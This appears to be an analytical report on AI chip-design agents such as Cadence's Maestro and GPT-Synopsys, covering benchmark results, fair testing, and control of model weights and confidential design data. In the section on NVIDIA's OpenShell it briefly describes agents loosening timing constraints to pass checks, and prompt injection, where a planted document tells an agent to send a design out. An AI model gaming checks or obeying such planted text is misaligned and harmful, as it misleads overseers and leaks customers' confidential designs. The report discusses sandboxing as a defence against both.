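Cadence hasn't published Maestro's score on any public benchmark. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, introduced CVDP, the most widely used of the demanding benchmarks for hardware code. It has 783 problems in 13 categories, selected from 1,313 that about 35 hardware engineers wrote. The best model in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@1 of 34% on the single-turn code generation problems.

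Results have since risen sharply. The table compares that model's single attempts with ChipArc's results in November 2026, using the general-purpose model Kimi K3.

| Kind of problem | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single attempt | Kimi K3 in ChipArc, first draft | Kimi K3 in ChipArc, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing RTL code | 34% | 55% | 91% |
| Writing RTL from a specification | 48% | 58% | 99% |
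| Modifying RTL | 45% | 58% | 89% |
| Improving RTL | 44% | 75% | 98% |
| Debugging | 53% | 66% | 100% |
| Writing testbench stimulus | 25% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Writing testbench checkers | 6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Writing assertions | 19% | Not tested | Not tested |

Much of the progress comes from letting an agent repair its work. ChipArc passed 182 of the 302 problems on the first draft and 286 after repairs. It also passed 73 of 75 harder tasks set inside whole code repositories. But it ran the benchmark's official tests after each change and used the results to guide the next one. A team designing a new block has no finished set of tests, so it will probably have a lower success rate.

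Some of the passing designs were also wrong. NVIDIA withholds CVDP's reference solutions to keep them out of training data, which makes the tests hard to audit, as *GateTruth* (2026) points out. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues found substitutes for many of these solutions, such as the original code from before NVIDIA inserted a bug. They showed at least 31 of ChipArc's 448 passing designs were faulty. One stopwatch design had passed by chance and failed on 21 of 40 different sets of random inputs. Stricter tests lowered the score on the 302 problems from 286 to 275.

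The gaps in the table are in verification. *ChipCraftBrain* left out the same three categories (187 problems) because their official tests need Xcelium, Cadence's commercial simulator. *DVBench* covers similar work with 95 complete verification jobs, on designs of up to 22,722 lines. An agent succeeds at a job only if its testbench passes every check, from coverage to detecting planted bugs. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 21% of the jobs, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 17%. Testbenches with high coverage did not reliably find bugs.

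*AIChipBench* also leaves plenty of room for improvement. Its correctness tasks require a complete circuit that matches a reference exactly. Its PPA tasks start from a correct circuit, which an agent must make at least 5% faster with at most 2% more logic while keeping it correct.

| Model | Correct designs, average over 12 tasks | Improved designs, out of 384 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 151 (39%) |
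| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.9% | 111 (29%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.8% | 123 (32%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.3% | 184 (48%) |

Claude Fable 5.1 came last at building correct circuits but first at speeding them up, and a buyer would miss this important difference if given only a single quality figure. The median gain among successful speed-ups was 12% to 17%, depending on the model.

These scores limit what Cadence's 30% could mean. An agent that already passes 95% of RTL problems can't raise its pass rate by 30%, so on such work the figure would have to refer to fewer failures, better PPA or a comparison with a much weaker rival. A 30% gain in pass rate is possible on complete verification jobs, where it could mean a relative rise from 21% to 27% or a rise of 30 percentage points, from 21% to 51%.

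### A fair test

Cadence, or a customer with early access, could resolve most of this with one experiment that runs three models in the same Super Agent: Maestro, the base model before Cadence trained it, and a leading general-purpose model from the same month, identified by version and settings. Comparing Maestro with the base model would show what Cadence's training added, and comparing it with the general-purpose model would show whether a customer should pay for Maestro.

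All three would get the same instructions, design tools and limits on time and money. Wang, Li and colleagues tested their four models this way, with the same agent program and starting files. A limit in dollars is fairer than a limit in tokens, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and the price per token varies.

Testing two models in the same agent can still favour one of them. Cadence says it trains Maestro with its own Super Agents, so a rival model tested in them would be in an unfamiliar setting. The ChipArc study had the reverse problem when it compared two agents on the same model. The researchers had to replace ACE-RTL's specialised generator, and they acknowledge that the original version may perform better. A second test of the rival model, in the agent that suits it best, would show how much the choice of agent matters.

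The testers should use designs that no model has seen, such as blocks that a customer has finished but never published. They should also hide the final tests from the agents. In *AIChipBench*, 148 designs passed every public test and then failed the final evaluation. When the researchers tried 69 accepted designs on new inputs and conditions, 45 failed at least once within the number of steps the original tests had covered. For PPA, the testers should count only correct designs and measure them after placement and routing. Of 569 designs that met the improvement target before that stage, 74 missed it afterwards.

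Testers need to run each model many times because results vary between runs. MAGE, another agent in the ChipArc study, solved 76, 84 and 82 of the same 92 tasks in three runs, while ChipArc solved 89, 89 and 88. ChipArc's lead therefore ranged from four to 13 tasks, depending on which runs were compared. Testers would need about 170 independent attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. Running both models on the same tasks would reduce that number somewhat.

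The report should then give the result for every task, including those where Maestro did worse, and the spread across repeated attempts. It should also give the cost per accepted design, including tool time and engineers' review hours. A team that mainly does physical design could then look at the floorplanning and timing tasks separately and use its own licence and labour costs to calculate the cost per design.

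## Who runs the models and holds the design data

Before a design agent can fix a memory controller, a language model must read the controller's RTL, specification and test logs. Whoever runs the model therefore handles files that a chip company normally shows to very few outsiders. Cadence lets customers run Maestro on their own computers, while Synopsys and OpenAI plan to run their competing model, GPT-Synopsys, on OpenAI's computers.

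### Four kinds of control

A customer has to settle where the model runs, who holds its weights, who may train it further, and who can see the design files. Suppliers tend to describe this control with one word, such as "secure" or "on-premises".

An on-premises model runs on computers the customer operates. A hosted model runs on computers the supplier owns or rents, and the customer's software sends it text over a network.

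A customer with a usable copy of a model's weights (its parameters) can keep the same version throughout a chip project, whereas the operator of a hosted model can change or retire it. Having the weights may not be enough, because a supplier can encrypt them and tie them to a licence key that expires. EDA companies have long controlled their tools with such keys.

Further training requires a licence that permits it and either access to the weights or a supplier willing to do the training. Who can read the design files depends only partly on where the model runs. An on-premises system may still send error reports to its supplier, and a hosted service may block its own staff from reading customers' files.

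Having one kind of control doesn't guarantee the others. A model can run on the customer's own server under a licence that forbids training. A customer can also freely train an open-weight model such as Nemotron on a machine rented in a public cloud.

### Why companies guard designs and process data

The RTL of an unreleased chip would show a competitor what the product will do, often a year or more before it goes on sale. It would also save the competitor work. For example, a good memory controller reorders requests to open each row as seldom as possible, and its rules for doing so are hard to work out from a finished chip. Verification records are also sensitive because they list known bugs, some of which may be security flaws that remain in chips already sold.

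Process data belongs to the foundry, the company that manufactures the chips. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, files that describe how its transistors behave and how close together it can print shapes. A rival foundry could use the kit to learn how dense and fast the process is, and perhaps how it works. In 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged former employees of TSMC, the largest foundry, with stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process.

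Chip companies sign confidentiality agreements to get these kits, so they can't show them to an AI supplier without permission. TSMC didn't support design work in approved clouds until 2018. Similar restrictions often cover blocks that chip companies license from others, such as processor cores.

Different steps of the design flow expose different files. An agent that writes the controller's RTL needs the specification and perhaps some older code, but no process data. An agent that repairs a slow path must read the delays of the foundry's cells, and one that corrects a layout needs the spacing rules as well. A company might therefore accept a hosted model for early design but refuse one for physical design.

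Engineers can also give away data accidentally. In 2023, Samsung restricted staff use of ChatGPT and similar services after engineers pasted internal source code into one of them. An agent sends the same kind of data automatically, many times an hour.

### Where Maestro can run

Customers can install the Super Agents, the Maestro models and Cadence's EDA tools together on their own computers, EconoTimes reported. They can also run them in Cadence's cloud or in a secure public cloud. Installing all three locally lets customers keep the layout and the foundry's files on site, which they couldn't do if the model were local but the tools were hosted elsewhere.

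The customer then needs suitable hardware. A model usually takes two bytes of memory per parameter, so one with 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, with a little room for the text it is processing. At the same precision, a model the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, takes 1,100 gigabytes, which requires at least 14 such GPUs. Storing each parameter in four bits cuts that to 275 gigabytes and four GPUs, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy.

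Whether local hardware saves money depends on how much it is used. If a server with eight GPUs costs $300,000, lasts four years, and costs another $25,000 a year to power and maintain, it costs $100,000 a year even if it sits idle. The ChipStack job that used 10 million tokens would cost $30 on a hosted model at the assumed price of $3 per million. The customer would have to run about nine such jobs every day before the server became cheaper, excluding whatever Cadence charges for Maestro. For many companies, confidentiality will be a better reason than cost to run the models locally.

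Customers in Europe may have another option. In October 2026, Cadence announced a platform in Munich with NVIDIA (Design & Reuse, *Cadence Unveils Europe's First Sovereign AI Platform*). In cloud computing, "sovereign" usually means that data stays in a chosen country or region and under its laws. But under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even when it is stored abroad. Cadence is an American company, so a European customer would want to know who operates the platform and who holds its encryption keys.

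### Training Maestro on a customer's designs

Cadence says customers can further train Maestro models on their own designs, data and workflows. A chip company could pair its old specifications with the RTL its engineers wrote, so the model learns the company's naming rules and standard interfaces. It could also use reinforcement learning, scored by its own regression tests. Records of past debugging may be the most useful material, because they connect a symptom in a log with the change that fixed it, and no outside developer has them.

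Training a model takes more hardware than running it. With a common method, updating every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 512 gigabytes, eight times what is needed to run it. Low-rank adaptation needs less memory because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The adapter may be less than a hundredth of the model's size, so a company could keep a separate one for each project.

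Separate adapters would also help with a confidentiality problem inside the company. Language models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data. Socionext, one of the customers in Cadence's announcement, designs custom chips for other companies. If such a firm trained a single model on everyone's projects, an engineer who asked for a memory controller might get a near copy of another client's. The trained weights therefore need the same protection as the designs used to train them.

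A company may not have the right to train on everything in its design folders. A typical chip contains the company's own RTL, blocks licensed from other firms and cells from the foundry's library, and some licences may forbid using such material for training. Sorting these files could take longer than the training.

A customer that trains the model further should also keep the version Cadence delivered and test both on recent blocks that were left out of the training data. Extra training on a few hundred similar designs can make a model better at those designs but worse at everything else, including following the format its agent expects. Some of the Verilog models in the study by Collini and colleagues had lost much of their flexibility in this way.

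### What stays with Cadence

In its release, as copied at Design & Reuse, Cadence describes Maestro as a "secure, Cadence-managed platform" and also offers "customer-controlled on-premises deployment". Both can be true if Cadence manages the software and the customer manages the computers. Cadence might only supply updates, or its staff might log in to the customer's installation to maintain it, which would give them a way to reach the design files.

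Under any of these arrangements, Cadence would probably keep ownership of the original weights, the agents' code and the skills it wrote for its tools. It would also decide when to release a new version and how long to support an old one. The customer's rights are less clear for things both sides helped to make, so a contract should name each of them, such as an adapter trained on the customer's designs, a Mental Model built from its specifications, or a skill that an agent revised during one of its projects.

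Billing may also require a connection. To charge by the token, Cadence would need a way to count tokens on the customer's servers. A daily total would reveal little, but a detailed log of requests could include file names, signal names or whole prompts.

Cadence also sells ready-made memory controllers and other chip blocks, so it competes in a small way with customers that design their own. These customers will want Cadence to promise that what its support staff see doesn't reach the engineers who design its blocks.

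### When a local agent calls a hosted model

Maestro's agents can also use frontier models from other developers, most of which are available only as hosted services. An agent running on the customer's own server could therefore send text to another company's computers.

Suppose the agent can't tell from the specification whether the eleven-tick wait also applies just after a refresh, so it asks a hosted model. A useful prompt would include the relevant paragraphs of the specification, the counter's RTL and part of the failing test's log. How well the model can help depends on how much of the design it receives.

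Sending even a small share of model calls to a hosted model can disclose a lot of design data. If a tenth of the calls in that 10-million-token ChipStack job went to a hosted model, they would contain about a million tokens. The design's entire RTL is 12,500 lines, or between 125,000 and 190,000 tokens, so it would fit at least five times over. The hosted model wouldn't necessarily receive every line, because agents repeat much of the same text from one call to the next.

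Software can remove names from a prompt before it leaves the company, for instance by replacing every signal name in the controller with a number. That hides the product's name, but an experienced engineer or a good language model could still recognise a memory controller from its structure and read off the eleven-tick wait. Removing more of the content makes the model's answer less useful.

The hosted model's operator can agree not to store prompts or train on them. This lowers the risk and may satisfy a company that already keeps its designs in a cloud, though the operator still processes the text. A customer whose foundry agreement forbids even that processing has to block calls to hosted models and use an open-weight model on its own servers instead. It should then measure the agents' performance in this setup, because results from a mixture of Maestro and frontier models may not carry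 over. Cadence did not say in its announcement which mixture produced its quality and token figures.

### What OpenShell restricts

A customer that wants to block such calls can't rely on an instruction in the prompt, because a language model may not follow it. Cadence describes NVIDIA's OpenShell as "a secure environment for running autonomous agents". Software of this kind generally sits between the agent and the computer and restricts which files the agent can read or change, which programs it can start, and which network addresses it can contact. If the model generates a forbidden command, the software blocks it.

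For the memory controller, the rules might let an agent read the specification, edit the RTL, start Xcelium and Jasper, and contact the local Maestro server. They would block access to other projects, the foundry's files and the internet. They could also make the timing constraints read-only, so an agent couldn't loosen them.

Such restrictions also protect against outsiders. An agent reads documents that other people wrote, and a malicious document could contain hidden instructions to send the design to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model may follow those instructions, but the agent can't send the design to that address if the environment blocks the connection.

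The protection is weaker for connections that the rules allow. If an agent may contact a hosted frontier model, a rule based only on addresses won't stop it from including confidential RTL in the prompt. Restrictions on an agent also don't limit what a human administrator can open. Strict rules can make debugging harder, because an agent that can't read a neighbouring block may miss a bug that starts there.

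When Cadence announced Maestro on 26 October, it was still integrating OpenShell's reference architecture, NVIDIA's recommended way of setting it up, according to EconoTimes. NVIDIA describes Cadence as already using OpenShell to secure ChipStack, and an earlier Cadence release presented the two together as a way to move from supervised trials to autonomous production work. Early-access customers should ask which agents in their installation OpenShell covers. Until it covers all of them, ordinary firewalls and file permissions can provide some of the same protection, but they take more work to adjust for each task.

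### GPT-Synopsys and its terms

Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys on 30 September 2026, four weeks before Maestro. According to the release, which Design & Reuse republished as *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, it will be a version of OpenAI's frontier models specialised to operate Synopsys's EDA tools. Engineers will give agents a goal, such as closing timing on a block, and review the result. The companies said early work with leading chipmakers was under way.

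OpenAI will license Synopsys's tools to develop the model, which gives OpenAI the same sort of feedback that Cadence gets from its own tools. The two companies will share the revenue. *AI加速晶片開發* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of foreign press reports, cites Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, on the terms. OpenAI pays Synopsys a training subscription while the model learns to use the tools, and the companies then divide what customers pay to use the model. Ghazi said the deal would add to Synopsys's existing business rather than reduce it. That is plausible, because an agent that tries fifty versions of a block runs the tools far more often than an engineer who tries five.

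OpenAI will host the model, so it will have the weights in practice, regardless of who owns them under the contract with Synopsys. The release doesn't mention letting customers run the model themselves or train their own version.

The model will not be trained on customers' data, according to the release. This should keep one customer's design from appearing in an answer to another, but the model also won't learn a company's coding habits or its history of bugs. The customer's agents would have to include that knowledge in each prompt, and the customer would pay for the extra tokens unless the service has a fixed price.

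A promise not to train on data also doesn't guarantee that nobody can see it. The companies say the service will encrypt data in storage and in transit, let customers set how long it keeps data and who has permission to use it, and support audits. But in an ordinary hosted service, the server has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it, and the data's safety then depends on the operator's access controls.

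Synopsys and OpenAI will sell computing power, the model and tool licences as one bundle, which suggests the design tools can run within the service. If they do, a customer using them for physical design would have to upload its netlists and the foundry's files as well as its prompts, and would need the foundry's agreement.

OpenAI also designs its own chips. On 18 November, it published an account of how its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. A company designing a rival chip with OpenAI's models would be sending its plans to a competitor's servers. The contract and access controls may well be sound, but some companies will refuse to send them anyway.

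### The best case for each

The table compares the two as their suppliers have described them.

| | Maestro | GPT-Synopsys |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Customer's premises, Cadence's cloud or a secure public cloud | Infrastructure hosted by OpenAI |
| Who holds the weights | Cadence, with a copy on the customer's computers if installed there | OpenAI |
| Who may train it further | Cadence, and customers using their own designs | OpenAI and Synopsys, without customers' data |
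| Who can see design files | On premises, the customer and the operator of any hosted model the agents call | The customer and the service's operators, within its access controls |
| What the customer buys | Price not announced | A bundle of computing, model and tool licences |

Maestro's arrangement best suits a large chip company with years of its own designs, enough steady work to keep its servers busy, and strict agreements with its foundry. Such a company can keep the whole process inside its own network, train the models on material that no competitor has, and keep the same version until a chip goes to the factory. If its agents don't use hosted models, it doesn't have to rely on another company's promises about how prompts are handled. But it has to buy and run the hardware and employ people who can train a model and notice when training has made it worse.

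GPT-Synopsys looks more attractive to a start-up with twenty engineers and no GPUs. The start-up wouldn't need to guess how much hardware to buy, and it could use a lot of computing in the last weeks before manufacture and almost none afterwards. It would also benefit as OpenAI improves its models. Besides the work on Jalapeño, OpenAI reported that its models had improved processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, and it attributed part of the progress to GPT-6 Astra. These results show that a frontier developer can bring skill to chip design, but a start-up might not do as well because OpenAI's engineers were using their own models and knew them well.

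The choice of model may depend more often on the stage of the work than on the size of the company. RTL for a routine block contains few secrets and no foundry data, so the strongest available model is a sensible choice wherever it runs. Physical design on an advanced process involves the most restricted files and long, repetitive tool runs, so a smaller local model is easier to justify.

### Siemens and Synopsys's own agents

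Synopsys is also post-training Nemotron models that customers can run themselves, so the choice between hosted and local models isn't simply a choice between Synopsys and Cadence. Synopsys also sells agents that don't depend on OpenAI. At a design conference in July, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated teams of agents that run design, verification and debugging, and it has since introduced a platform for them called Autopilot. GPT-Synopsys will connect to Autopilot, and its developers also intend it to work with customers' own agent programs.

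Siemens also offers agents for chip design. Downing found that all three suppliers have built their agents largely on NVIDIA's software. Synopsys has a multi-year partnership with NVIDIA that covers agents and faster design tools. A customer that switches EDA suppliers may therefore be able to keep its GPUs, and perhaps its base model. The customer would still depend on NVIDIA, whose chips compete with those of many EDA customers. Running NVIDIA's software locally doesn't in itself send NVIDIA any designs.

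### Changing supplier

Even before agents, chip companies could find it hard to change EDA supplier. The RTL moves easily, since every supplier's tools read Verilog and SystemVerilog, and standard formats exist for netlists, timing constraints and finished layouts. The scripts that run the tools are harder to move, and so are engineers' habits. With agents, companies also have to move instruction files, stored knowledge about each design and, in some cases, trained weights.

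A customer that leaves Maestro may have to give up the model it trained. An adapter works only with the exact model it was trained on, and Cadence's licence would probably end the customer's right to use that model. Even if Cadence let the customer keep both, the model would have learned Cadence's commands and report formats. Its knowledge of Xcelium's options, for example, would not help it run a Synopsys simulator.

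If a customer changes suppliers, its training data will be more useful than the model's weights. Specifications paired with RTL, tests that caught real bugs and records of successful repairs could help train the next supplier's model. The customer should store them in ordinary files outside the platform and check that its contract lets it use them elsewhere. Tool licences may restrict what customers do with the tools' output, so Cadence timing reports might be harder to take to another supplier than the RTL they describe.

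Leaving GPT-Synopsys would be simpler in one respect, because the customer would have no trained model or servers to write off. But because the subscription is a bundle, a customer that ended it in the middle of a project might lose the model, the computing and some of its tool licences on the same day. A customer that keeps separate Synopsys licences could return to running the tools by hand or with another model, though it should check that it isn't paying for the same licence twice. The companies have announced the revenue-sharing arrangement but not what customers will pay.

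OpenAI could also replace the model in the middle of a customer's project. The customer should ask how long each version will remain available and keep a set of its own test jobs to run on every new one.

Under either arrangement, if a chip company signs a contract for several years and lets its own verification staff shrink in the meantime, it will have less bargaining power when the contract ends, even if all its files are portable. Ghazi told Reuters that Synopsys was working on new agreements in which large customers would pay more for AI tools, including "agent engineers".

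The most portable approach is for the customer to write its own controlling program, in which both the model and the design tools can be replaced. The customer could then run the same job on GPT-Synopsys and on a local Nemotron model, which it can customise with NVIDIA's NeMo software, and compare the results. But it would have to build and maintain much of what AgentStack and Autopilot already provide. This is realistic for a company with a large software team, but probably not for the twenty-engineer start-up. The start-up can still keep its specifications, tests and repair records in its own storage, and try one finished block with a second supplier before it renews the contract.
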